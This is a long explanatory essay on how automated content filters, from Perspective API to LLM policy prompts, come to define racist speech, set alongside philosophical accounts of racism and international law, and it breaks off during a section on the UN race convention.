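# Who decides what counts as racial prejudice in automated content filters

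## Where in an automated filter is the definition of racism set?

An automated content filter is software that checks whether a post breaks a website's rules. Depending on the result, it may delete the post, push it down the feed, attach a warning or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks and newspaper comment sections use these filters because people post far more than paid staff could read. Most of these services ban racist posts as hate speech, which roughly means speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, caste or religion, though the exact definition varies between laws and platforms.

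People disagree about which posts are racist. They differ, for example, over whether a joke about an accent is racist or affectionate, and whether insults aimed at white people count. The filter returns an answer anyway, so somebody must have supplied a definition in advance. The platform's published rules are the natural place to look for it, but annotators, engineers and sometimes a customer at another company each narrow or widen those rules before a post is removed. Some of them probably never thought of themselves as defining racism.

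### From a written rule to a score

The earliest filters compared each post with a list of banned words, and a small change in spelling was enough to get past them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Spotify, traces how platforms moved from such lists to classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples. A classifier gives each new post a score, such as its probability of being hateful.

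Policy staff first write a rule, for instance that users may not attack people because of their race. One sentence is not enough to label posts consistently, so staff expand it into guidelines that cover difficult cases, such as a quoted slur, a rap lyric, or a news report about a lynching. Annotators, who are often contractors, apply the guidelines to thousands of example posts and mark each as a violation or not. Engineers then train the classifier on those labels, which means adjusting the model's internal weights until its output fits the pattern in them. The model is trained only on the labeled examples, so the written rule affects it only indirectly.

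The classifier gives each new post a score, say 0.83. People have chosen the threshold above which the filter acts and the action it takes. If the user appeals, a person may review the post, and the outcome can become a label for the next round of training.

The definition of racism can differ between stages of this process. Annotators may disagree about a post. Platforms also revise their guidelines, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old posts is often impractical, so a classifier may still learn partly from a definition that the policy team has dropped.

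### Perspective API, the best-documented classifier

In 2017, Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched Perspective API, a free service that returned a score for each comment a website sent it. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that the service had more than 1,000 partners, including publishers such as the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered 18 languages and was used almost two billion times a day.

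Perspective API's main score measured "toxicity", which the service's own *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A separate score for "identity attack" covered race. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or examined the service and found that many researchers still used the toxicity score to study hate speech. Toxicity and hate speech are different, because a comment can argue politely that one race is inferior, or be full of swear words without attacking anyone.

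The training labels came from crowd workers. According to a copy of the documentation hosted by modsys, three to ten raters tagged each comment, and the label was the share who tagged it as toxic, so a comment tagged by seven of ten raters was labeled 0.7. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues report that the instructions let raters tag a comment on either ground alone. The labels, and therefore the scores, reflected a broader definition than the one Jigsaw published.

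Jigsaw's customers, rather than Jigsaw itself, set the threshold that determined what happened to a comment. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plugin for news sites that rejected any comment scoring above a set level, 0.8 by default. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported an early test in which a comment that began "As a Black woman" and merely agreed with the previous commenter scored 32%, while the same comment from "a French man" scored 3%. A site using the default would have published both. A site with a threshold of 0.3 would have rejected only the Black woman's comment, even though no written rule called for that.

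The meaning of a threshold could also change without the customer doing anything, because Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that ran a well-known research collection of text snippets through a later version. About 10,000 snippets went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Jigsaw had defensible reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. But a newspaper that had left its setting at 0.8 was now enforcing a different standard and might not have known.

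### The policy prompt

The newer design replaces the classifier with a large language model (LLM), the kind of general text model behind chatbots. Staff write the rule as instructions to the model, called the policy prompt, and the model applies it to each post. Staff can change the definition of racism by editing the prompt, without labeling a new dataset or retraining the model.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally describes a filter whose input joins the text of a task instruction, a policy and the content. The filter outputs an estimated probability that the content violates the policy, along with its written reasoning, so someone still has to choose a threshold. The paper's sample prompt also has slots for the username, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A filter could use those details to try to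 distinguish a member of a group reclaiming a slur from an outsider using it, which Perspective could not do because it received only an isolated piece of text.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that opens with "You are an expert content moderator for a social media platform" and tells the model to apply only the labels defined in the supplied policy. In one experiment, posts with several images risked making the prompt too long for the model, so the researchers cut the policy down to its labels. This sensible engineering fix also determined how much of the definition reached the model.

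Labelled examples are also still used. The same paper describes giving the model ten already-decided posts for each forbidden category and ten harmless ones for contrast. *Case as Judge* (2026) goes further and keeps the definition mainly in a library of past cases, so a platform changes its policy by relabelling those cases. Whoever picks and labels them does the job annotators used to do, but each label affects the filter much more because there are far fewer examples.

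Palla and colleagues point to a real loss here. When thousands of labels carry the definition, one annotator's misreading tends to wash out in the mass. A prompt has no such cushion, and a badly chosen word in it bears on every post the filter judges. (Whether models reliably do what a prompt tells them is a separate problem; even a change of formatting can alter their decisions.)

Many services use a guard model, an LLM trained for moderation, with a built-in or supplied list of harms. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, so OpenAI supplies the definition. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept an outside policy, which, according to Hartmann and colleagues, moves the choice of definition to whoever writes the prompt. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model of this kind, claims that developers can enforce their own standards "without relying on predefined value judgments".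 This seems too strong, because a policy may forbid "dehumanising comparisons" without listing them, and what the model then counts as dehumanising comes from its training, which its developer controlled.

### Five choices of value

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) breaks a definition of hate speech down into choices for anyone building a dataset: which groups can be targets, how to treat dominant groups, whether the speaker's identity matters, what kind of negative reference counts, and what consequences the speech might have. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) shows how such choices combine into a definition. Its example, for a dataset on sexual orientation, leaves out dominant groups and applies regardless of who is speaking. To count as hate speech, a text must include a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic, and must also insult the minority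 or incite violence, hate or discrimination against it. Changing any one of these choices would produce a different but still coherent definition.

That list covers labelling but not how the filter acts. Someone must also decide which of the filter's mistakes are worse. Merging the list's two questions about groups and adding this one gives five choices, and the people who make them differ somewhat between the two designs.

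| Choice | A case that turns on it | Who chooses, with a classifier | Who chooses, with an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups the rule protects | An insult to white people; an insult to a caste | Policy staff | The prompt's author, or the developer of a guard model with a fixed list |
| Which acts count as attacks | A slur; a stereotype; a misleading crime statistic | Policy staff in the guidelines, contractors in the labels | The prompt's author, with the developer's training filling the gaps |
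| How severe the attack must be | A sneer as against a call for violence | Policy staff, and the raters who tag or pass each post | The prompt's author |
| Whether speaker and context matter | A reclaimed slur; abuse quoted by its victim | Policy staff, and the engineers who choose the model's inputs | The prompt's author, and the engineers who decide what else goes into the prompt |
| Which error is worse | A borderline joke | The platform or customer that sets the threshold | The same, plus any instruction on what to do in doubt |

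A policy team can most easily lose control without noticing when a decision depends on speaker and context. The team may write a generous exception for people who quote abuse to condemn it, but if the engineers feed the filter one sentence at a time, it has little context for applying that exception.

A threshold implies a ratio between the harms of two errors, removing a post wrongly and leaving a racist post up. Suppose a post has probability *p* of breaking the rule, a wrongful removal does harm *F*, and a racist post left up does harm *M*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* if the post is removed and *p* × *M* if it stays up, so removal is less harmful when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, while 0.8 treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss. Any site that installed the Coral plugin and left the setting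 alone took that ratio from the software's default.

Even this assumes that the score is a true probability, and Perspective's was not. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled its scores on a test set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% probability of toxicity on that test set, it would mean a probability of about 4% on a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic. Publishers who thought they were rejecting comments that were 80% likely to be toxic may have been rejecting comments that were much less likely to be.

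### Why accuracy presupposes a standard

Companies tend to answer complaints about filters with accuracy figures, which depend on a standard for what counts as racist. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts (1%) are racist by some standard A. A filter that catches 90% of them correctly removes 9,000 and misses 1,000 (false negatives). If it also flags 2% of the other 990,000 posts, it wrongly removes 19,800 (false positives). Its precision, the share of its removals that are correct, is therefore 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%.

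People who hold a broader standard, B, would agree with A about the first 10,000 posts but would also regard 10,000 of the 19,800 "wrongful" removals as racist. By their count, 19,000 of the 28,800 removals were correct, so the same filter has a precision of 66%. People with a narrower standard, who accept only 6,000 of the original 9,000 catches, would put its precision at 21%.

A broader standard can also make the filter look worse, because people who hold B will probably find more racism among the posts that stayed up. If they count 20,000 racist posts there in addition to the 1,000 that A counted as missed, then by standard B the filter caught 19,000 of 40,000 racist posts. That is less than half, compared with 90% by standard A.

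Accuracy still means something once someone has fixed a standard, because one filter can meet that standard better than another. A filter that flags people for naming their own race is bad by nearly anyone's standard. But an accuracy figure can't settle a disagreement between people who hold A and people who hold B, because whoever computed it had already chosen A or B.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. That is a share of everything posted, not of what was removed, so a platform that removed 0.2% of all content and was wrong about half of those removals would also report 0.1%. "Incorrectly" presumably means by Meta's own rules, since those are the rules its reviewers apply.

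### The change under way in 2026

Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and offers customers no direct help in moving to another. Some customers had already moved. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread on the forum software's own site, one reply says customers now use an LLM feature that does the same work and adapts to each community.

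Site owners who never liked Jigsaw's idea of toxicity benefit from being able to write their own in an LLM prompt. The change mostly disadvantages outsiders, because Perspective gave researchers a single tool, flawed but shared, to test and criticise. Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models, and they want anyone who uses an LLM to judge toxicity to disclose the prompt.

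Meta's move affects many more people. In May 2025, Meta wrote that it was beginning to see LLMs do better than human reviewers in "select policy areas", NPR reported (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) called these systems LLMs, though Meta's announcement did not, and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied human moderators.

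In Meta's early results, its systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The examples do not include racist speech. People rarely dispute whether a shop is fake, so success at finding fake shops is weak evidence of how well the systems handle posts where people dispute the definition.

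*Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, summarises a Financial Times report of 25 June 2026 that cited four people with knowledge of the matter. LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers, and for some types of content the cut in human review might pass 90%. Appeals still usually went to people. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds, from the same report, that Meta had trained the models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals and had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

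Both details affect who sets the definition. Through the training, contractors' and employees' past judgements still influence the new system alongside the policy prompt, so the two designs are less separate in practice than on paper. Since the switch of models, a different developer's training determines how the system handles cases the same rules leave unclear. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that its Community Standards are not changing, "only" the way it enforces them, and that its own experts still write the policies, train the models and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The published text may well be unchanged, but that doesn't mean the same posts will be removed.

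Staff have since complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 percent more violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Those are averages, with no separate figure for racial hate. Meta says that before deployment it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so those reviewers' reading of the rules would be the nearest thing to a standard A. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise may partly reflect more people reporting takedowns, and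 the count also does not separate out disputes about race.

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but worried about LLMs "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms". By October, according to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it had had confidential early access to Meta's new system and was preparing guidance for the whole industry.

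## What do people disagree about when they disagree about racism?

Anyone who sets up a filter has to decide whether white people can be targets of racism, whether praise can be racist, and whether it matters who is speaking. Philosophers and anti-racist activists have argued over these questions for decades, mostly without filters in mind, and their definitions lead to different verdicts on quite ordinary posts. Take these four:

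- "White people are all liars."
- "Asians are just naturally brilliant at maths."
- A Black user greets a Black friend with a reclaimed slur, a word that racists used against Black people and that some Black people now use among themselves without contempt.
- "Black people commit far more violent crime than white people. That's just a fact."

### Ill will, false belief and contempt

Jorge Garcia, an American philosopher, thinks racism is a vice. On his 1996 definition, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014) sets out, a racist lacks proper concern or respect for people because of their race. She may want to hurt them, or she may care too little about them to avoid hurting them. In a weaker sense, an act is also racist if it comes from a belief she holds largely because she already dislikes the group.

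The strongest example for Garcia's view is a man with no power who hates Black people but never acts on it or tells anyone. He has a serious moral fault, and "racist" is the obvious word for him. Garcia can also explain why racism is always wrong, because ill will towards people for their race is always wrong.

According to the same course notes, Garcia's view implies that an offensive remark is racist only if racial hatred motivates it. Hernandez objects in *The Racial Veil*, citing a passage by Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer, about white people who talk down to a Black man without meaning anything by it. Fanon wrote that this "absence of will" is what makes it insulting.

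Kindly racists are also a problem for Garcia's definition of racism. Jefferson Davis, later president of the Confederacy, told the US Senate in 1860 that slavery was just a form of government for people who could not govern themselves. A slave owner who believed this might have felt affection for the people he owned. Garcia replies that seeing people as inferior is itself a kind of disregard, however gentle. Blum, who quotes Davis in the 2004 essay *What Do Accounts of "Racism" Do?*, finds this unconvincing because hating a woman and treating her as a child wrong her in different ways. Garcia's reply does seem to save the definition mainly by making it vaguer.

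Kwame Anthony Appiah's account of racism starts from belief. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his 1990 essay "Racisms", "racialism" is the belief that each race has an essence, a set of traits that its members share and outsiders lack. Appiah thinks this is false but morally neutral in itself. An "extrinsic" racist uses supposed differences in morals or intelligence to justify treating races differently, like an employer who turns away Black applicants because he thinks them less able. An "intrinsic" racist values one race above others just because it is that race. Appiah's later lecture, *What Is Racism?* (2024), describes racism as an ideology of inherited essences and racial rank, which then shows up in people's feelings and in institutions.

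This approach is attractive because it makes racism partly a mistake, which evidence can count against. Garcia objects that a man can hate his neighbour for his race without holding any theory of racial inferiority. Tommie Shelby, a philosopher at Harvard, helps Appiah by replying that it is hard to say what hating someone "because he is black" means unless the hater has some belief about what being black involves. *Moral status of believing in races*, a 2024 reply to Appiah, disputes the claim that racialism is harmless. It argues that believing in races already wrongs people because it stereotypes them in a way that undermines their agency. A student who worked hard for her maths results might agree if people kept attributing them to her being Asian.

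Blum (2002), in *I'm Not a Racist, But…*, thinks racism has two basic forms, antipathy and "inferiorization", or treating a racial group as lesser. They often occur together but don't have to. Some antisemites resent Jews because they see them as too successful, and some slave owners were fond of people they looked down on.

Blum also wants to keep the word "racism" for grave cases. He describes a white police officer in Boston who hung a noose on a Black colleague's motorcycle, apparently as a joke. A newspaper then reported that the police saw "no racism". If the only choices are "racist" and "nothing to get upset about", he argues, people who rightly take the noose seriously will call it racist whatever the officer's motive, and the word will gradually lose its force. He wants more terms, such as "racial insensitivity" and "racial ignorance", for things that are wrong without being racist.

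The most useful part of Blum's account for moderation is his distinction between remarks and the people who make them. He holds that a joke is racist if it portrays a group as contemptible or hateful, even if the teller only wanted to fit in, but that telling it does not make her "a racist". A filter has to judge posts, so its designers could apply this distinction without judging anyone's character.

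*Conceptual Inflation* (Liao and Hansen, 2026), which surveys the debate, reports an objection from another philosopher, Michael Hardimon, that a narrow definition protects white people's feelings at the expense of everyone else's interests. He also objects that it leaves out racial indifference and microaggressions (small everyday slights). Blum can answer that these things still matter morally even if they aren't called racism. That answer works less well for a filter with only one category, because content that doesn't count as "racist" stays up.

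### Domination, outcomes and power

Shelby himself defines racism as "misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes" about race that are widespread enough to help one group keep its dominance (in Haslanger, *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, 2017). This definition has the advantage of explaining how racial injustice can last in a society where few people feel hatred, and how decent people can take part in it. According to the blog post *Defining Racism* (2021), Shelby also thinks the word still carries moral condemnation under his definition, because racist ideologies rest on self-deception and "serve as vehicles for domination and exploitation".

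Blum objects that defining racism as an ideology would leave out some obvious racists. A man who hates Mexicans, and explains only that he doesn't like them, may have little or no ideology. In *Racism, Moralism, and Social Criticism* (2014), Shelby replies that political philosophy should come before moral philosophy here. On this view, racism is first a problem of liberty, jobs and the rule of law, and second a problem of individual character.

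Haslanger broadly agrees with Shelby but argues that an unjust society can make its own stereotypes come true, so a successful ideology is not always false. If poverty and uneven policing produced a higher conviction rate among Black people, the figure in the crime post could be correct and still mislead readers about its cause. Shelby's account leaves some room for this because he deliberately writes of a "cognitive defect" in ideologies, which is broader than falsehood.

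In *Black Power* (1967), the activist Stokely Carmichael (later Kwame Ture) and the political scientist Charles Hamilton introduced the term "institutional racism". They contrasted the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, which everyone could recognise as racist, with the hundreds of Black babies who died in the same city each year for lack of food, shelter and medical care. Many later writers use the term for any practice with unequal racial effects, even if nobody involved is biased. The idea is valuable because it draws attention to harms that have no obvious culprit.

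Blum's counterexample is seniority. When a firm lays off its newest workers first, Black workers often suffer most, because employers kept them out in earlier decades. But seniority also protects workers of every race from arbitrary bosses, and Blum thinks calling it racist implies a bad motive and condemns it before anyone has weighed its benefits. Defenders of a broad definition can reply that the term was meant to describe harm without motive, so people misread it if they infer a bad one. Liao and Hansen report that César Cabezas goes further, arguing that some widening of the concept is good and setting out criteria that a broad definition can meet.

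The institutional account of racism applies more naturally to a filter than to a single post. Perspective's early scores, for example, could have led a site to remove more comments because their writers mentioned being Black. A filter that did this would be a plausible example of institutional racism, even if everyone who built it meant well.

Writers usually credit the formula "prejudice plus power" to Patricia Bidol, an American educator who used it in 1970. *Prejudice plus power*, a wiki article, quotes a 1978 handbook in which the anti-racism trainer Judith Katz concluded that "people of color cannot be racist against whites in the United States". She wrote that they can be prejudiced but lack the power as a group to enforce it. The argument has force because dislike alone doesn't keep people out of houses and jobs, and a group that controls banks and employers can do much more harm with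 its dislike than a group that doesn't.

Blum replies that this conclusion wouldn't follow even if racism did require power. He imagines a class in a mostly Black school where Black students bully the only white pupil. The bullies are prejudiced and have power in that classroom. Idi Amin's government drove many Ugandans of Indian descent from the country in the 1970s. Advocates of the formula can say that they mean power across a whole society, because they want to explain inequality on that scale in places like the United States. That restriction is less arbitrary than Blum suggests, but it is difficult to build into a global filter, because its designers would need to know who dominates in each society and which society a post belongs to.

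Blum rejects the formula as a definition but accepts much of the moral thinking behind it. During racial protests in Bensonhurst, a white part of New York, residents waved watermelons at Black marchers. The marchers could not have hurt the residents in the same way by waving loaves of white bread. Blum gives four reasons for such differences: a group's history, its present standing, how often people attack it, and whether the act adds to an existing injustice. He concludes that insults to white people can be racist but are usually less serious. A platform could therefore treat an attack on any racial group as a violation but consider the group's history or lack of power when setting penalties.

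### How the accounts judge the four posts

The table applies the definitions to posts that their authors mostly did not discuss, so the verdicts are inferences.

| Account | "White people are all liars" | "Asians are naturally brilliant at maths" | The reclaimed slur | The crime claim | What the filter needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill will or disregard (Garcia) | Racist if hostility lies behind it | Probably not racist | Not racist | Racist if dislike of Black people lies behind it | The writer's motives |
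| False belief (Appiah) | Racist if it makes dishonesty an inborn trait and ranks white people lower for it | A false belief, but not racist until someone ranks or treats people by it | Not racist | Racist if it puts the difference down to an inferior nature | The text and what it implies |
| Antipathy or inferiorization (Blum) | Racist, but usually less grave than the reverse | A lesser fault | Probably not racist, though many Black people object to it | Racist if it portrays Black people as violent by nature | The text, what its words commonly mean, and some context |
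| Ideology (Shelby) | Probably not racist where white people dominate | Racist if it helps to excuse another group's disadvantage | Probably not racist | Racist if it misleads and helps to sustain injustice | What the belief does in that society |
| Institutional outcome (Carmichael and Hamilton) | Not in itself | Not in itself | Not in itself | Not in itself, but policies that rest on it may be | The effects of institutions, including the filter |
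| Prejudice plus power (Bidol) | Prejudiced but not racist, in the United States | Racist from a white American, only prejudiced from a Black one | Not racist | Racist if it is distorted and the writer belongs to the dominant group | The writer's race, and who holds power there |

The reclaimed slur is not automatically racist under any of the accounts, but a filter that processes only text may well remove it because the same word appears in so much abuse. Knowing that the writer is Black would help, but a platform would have to ask users their race or guess it from their profiles, and many would reasonably object to both.

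Under almost every account, whether the crime post counts as racist depends on some condition, and the conditions have little to do with each other. A moderator who agrees with Garcia would ask why the writer posted it. One who agrees with Shelby would ask whether it misleads people and how its spread affects Black people's lives. Both could remove the post for unrelated reasons, and an audit would record them as agreeing.

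Appiah's account and Blum's test for remarks come closest to what a filter can apply from the text alone. Even these require a judgement about what a sentence implies, since the meaning of the maths post depends heavily on the word "naturally" and the crime post may imply an inborn tendency without stating it. Engineers who give a filter nothing but text make it very hard to apply Garcia's account or prejudice plus power, whatever the policy team believes. Some of the philosophical choice may therefore depend on which data happened to be available.

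The disagreement is also narrower than it looks in the table. If a white supremacist writes that Black people are vermin and urges others to attack them, five of the six accounts would condemn the post, and Carmichael and Hamilton would certainly have called it individual racism. The accounts give different verdicts on milder or more ambiguous posts.

### A contested word, and perhaps a growing one

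In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts, such as democracy, are "essentially contested", meaning that people who use them properly will go on disagreeing about their proper use. Such a concept expresses a value judgement and has several parts, which people can weigh differently. It can also change as circumstances do. Each side knows that others dispute how it uses the concept. The sides also share an original example of the concept, which is how Gallie distinguished a contested concept from two different concepts with the same name.

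Racism fits this fairly well. Liao and Hansen note that the philosopher Leonard Harris suggested as much in 1998. Nearly everyone starts from Nazism, slavery and segregation, all of which combined hatred, false doctrine and a system of domination, and the rival accounts differ over which of these was essential. (Gallie was writing about achievements that people admire, so his scheme needs some adjustment for a term of condemnation.)

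Gallie did not think that an endless argument over a concept makes every use of the word equally good. He thought that people can have good reasons to move from one version of a contested concept to another, and that competition can improve all the versions. A person who denied that segregation was racist would be misusing the word, because segregation is the example all sides share. Calling racism a contested concept may still be premature, since careful analysis might yet find a single meaning. Garcia thinks there is one to find. Blum came to doubt it by 2004, and Shelby wrote in 2014 that the word no longer has a determinate everyday meaning. A platform cannot wait for this debate to end, so its filter will use one side's definition, and the platform could at least tell users whose definition it is.

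The psychologist Nick Haslam worries that psychological concepts of harm, including bullying, trauma and prejudice, have spread outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. He coined the term "concept creep" for this in 2016. For racism, the outward spread would be from people's beliefs to institutions, and the downward spread from committed segregationists to people who say something clumsy. If Haslam is right, a filter trained on recent labels may enforce a stricter standard than the one its users grew up with.

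Evidence for creep in the word "racist" is more mixed than critics of creep suggest. The philosophers Liao and Hansen searched a large historical collection of American English for uses of the adjective before 1967, the year *Black Power* was published. The earliest clear use they found for an institution, "racist courts", dates from 1942, and the earliest for a person from 1948. They counted 20 institutional uses and 21 individual ones. The numbers are small, quite a few cases are unclear, and Liao and Hansen do not treat the results as conclusive. But the results count against the common story that "racist" originally described individuals and that activists stretched it to institutions in the 1960s.

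David Rozado, a computer scientist, has shown that the word became much more frequent in the *New York Times* while prejudice in surveys was falling, and he takes this as evidence of creep. Liao and Hansen point out that people can use a word more often without changing what it means. In earlier work, they found that English speakers say "slightly racist" far more often than "almost racist", which suggests that in ordinary speech even a little racism makes something racist. That is a problem for Blum, who wants to keep the word for grave cases. It may also be a practical problem, because an LLM trained on ordinary English and told only to remove "racist" posts could apply quite a low bar.

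Other critics of the worry about concept creep accept that the meaning of "racism" has widened but deny that this is bad. People may have begun to notice wrongs they used to overlook, and Shelby argues that the best definition is the one that most helps the people racism harms. But even he has complained that others inflated the term when they extended it to cover the treatment of Latino people.

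David Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. When blue dots became rarer, the participants started to count some purple dots as blue. Moderators might do something similar with racism. If a filter removes the flagrant posts before anyone sees them, reviewers could begin to label milder posts as racist. Engineers would then train the next version on those labels, and the filter would become stricter without anyone having decided that it should.

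### Words, facts and values

Blum describes two people, Jane and Lourdes. Jane calls anything that goes wrong in matters of race "racism", and Lourdes uses the word only for serious wrongs. Jane would call the maths post racist and Lourdes would call it a silly generalisation, but they might agree exactly on how bad it is and disagree only about the word. One way to check whether they disagree about anything more is to have them describe the post without saying "racist". Blum points out that people managed without the word for a long time. In 1830 the Black abolitionist David Walker condemned slavery in the harshest terms, a century before the word came into use.

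Some philosophers who disagree about racism may be trying to answer different questions. Haslanger lists four that a theory of racism might answer: what makes someone a racist, which institutions burden racial groups, what exactly is wrong with racial injustice, and what explains its persistence. She allows that she and Shelby may disagree partly about which question the concept is supposed to answer. A definition that works very well for explaining why inequality lasts could still be bad for moderating comments.

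Platforms can avoid many disputes over the word "racism" by leaving it out of their rules. A rule against insulting people for their race covers the "liars" post whether or not the post is racist, and people who define racism as prejudice plus power could accept the rule, since they already agree that the post is prejudiced. The wording still matters to users because "racist" is perhaps the strongest condemnation in matters of race, so losing an account for "racism" gives them more to resent than losing it for "insults".

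Disputes over facts are different, because evidence can in principle resolve them. With the crime post, people might disagree about whether to measure crime by arrests, convictions or surveys of victims, what causes any difference, and whether such posts change how readers treat their Black neighbours. People also disagree about the wider society. Blum, writing in 2002, cites polling in which 60 percent of white Americans, but only 33 percent of Black Americans, thought that Black people had equal or better job opportunities. People who hold such different beliefs will disagree about which posts reinforce an injustice, even if they all accept Shelby's definition. Blum cautions, however, that 40 percent of white people did not hold "the white view" and a third of Black people did.

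People can disagree about values even when they agree on everything else. Suppose two moderators agree that the "liars" post is insulting, does little harm, and isn't connected to a history of oppression. One would remove it because nobody should have to put up with insults to their race, while the other would leave it up because she thinks restricting speech is justified only when an insult does serious harm. Better dictionaries and more data won't resolve their disagreement. Disputes over where to set a filter's threshold are often disagreements about values too.

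Platforms need different remedies for different kinds of dispute. Clearer guidelines help when annotators understand a word differently, and research helps when they disagree about effects. When they disagree about values, clearer guidelines will make annotators more consistent only by telling some of them to apply a standard they reject.

### Would a moral fact settle it?

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks whether moral claims can be true and, if so, what makes them true. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On that view, there could be a fact about whether the "liars" post wrongs white people, and even a majority could be mistaken about it.

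The obvious objection to moral realism is that people disagree so much about morality. J. L. Mackie, the best-known proponent of this objection, argued in 1977 that moral disagreement mostly reflects people's different ways of life, and that this explains it better than the idea that some people perceive moral facts badly. This is a serious argument, but it depends on which explanation is best, and disagreement alone doesn't establish its conclusion. People once disagreed about whether the earth moves, even though there was a fact of the matter. Realists can add that those who benefit from a racial hierarchy have strong motives for not seeing what is wrong with it, and that a good deal of the disagreement about racism concerns words or ordinary facts. It is hard to say how much disagreement would remain if those motives and disputes were set aside.

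If the realists are right, some standards are better than others, and a platform can't defend a careless definition of racism by saying that everyone has their own. But that doesn't settle who may enforce the correct standard. A doctor may be right about what her patient should eat and still have no right to lock his fridge. A platform needs a separate argument for its legitimacy, meaning its right to set a rule and enforce it on people who disagree. It is also hard to know who has found the correct standard, so a company that believes in moral facts but admits it may be wrong about them has a good reason to offer appeals.

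Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as a culture's. Gilbert Harman, who defended a version of this view, compared morality to motion, since an object moves only relative to a frame of reference. If he was right, nobody can justify a single worldwide rule by saying it is true for everyone. If contempt for a lower caste is acceptable by one town's standards but not by those of the company that runs the filter, the company would need some other reason to remove contemptuous posts there. It might say that users accepted its terms, or that strangers from many cultures need some common rules to talk to one another.

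Relativism does not make a local standard easy to justify either. The lower-caste residents live in the town too, and may reject what their neighbours accept. If a culture's standard is just the majority's opinion, a reformer who opposes the majority is wrong by definition. It would follow that an abolitionist in a slaveholding society was wrong about slavery, which is hard to believe. More careful relativists appeal to a culture's deeper commitments, which reformers can use to criticise its present habits. Haslanger discusses a similar method, "immanent" critique, in which critics show people that their practices contradict things they already accept. She recognises that this is difficult, because critics who argue from their own moral framework tend not to persuade anyone, while their opponents' framework may not support the change they want.

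The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that differences between cultures don't imply that outsiders should leave each culture alone, though people sometimes draw that conclusion. A duty not to interfere with other cultures would itself be a moral rule for everyone, which relativists say cannot exist. If a company came from a culture that approved of spreading its own standards, it could impose them abroad without doing wrong by those standards, and the people there could resist without doing wrong by theirs.

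## How do laws differ on what racist speech is?

A platform has to obey the law wherever it does business, even if it never settles what racism is. Legislators have mostly banned particular acts, such as stirring up hatred or insulting someone because of their race, rather than define "racism". They disagree about which acts to ban and who can be a victim, so the same post can be a crime in Brazil and constitutionally protected speech in the United States.

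### What the treaties require

ICERD, the convention on racial discrimination that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1965 and more than 180 states have joined, comes closest to a worldwide definition. Article 1 defines racial discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. The word "effect" covers harm that nobody intended, so the definition can include something like Carmichael and Hamilton's institutional racism. Article 1 protects majorities as well as minorities, although it exempts temporary measures that help a disadvantaged group catch up.

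Article 4 of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination requires member states to make it a crime to spread "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred" or to incite racial discrimination or violence. Taken alone, the ban on spreading such ideas would cover a pseudo-scientific essay that incites nobody. But states must carry out the article with "due regard" to other rights, including free expression, and governments disagree about how much that phrase limits what they must criminalize. In 2013 the UN committee that monitors the treaty advised states to reserve criminal law for serious cases.

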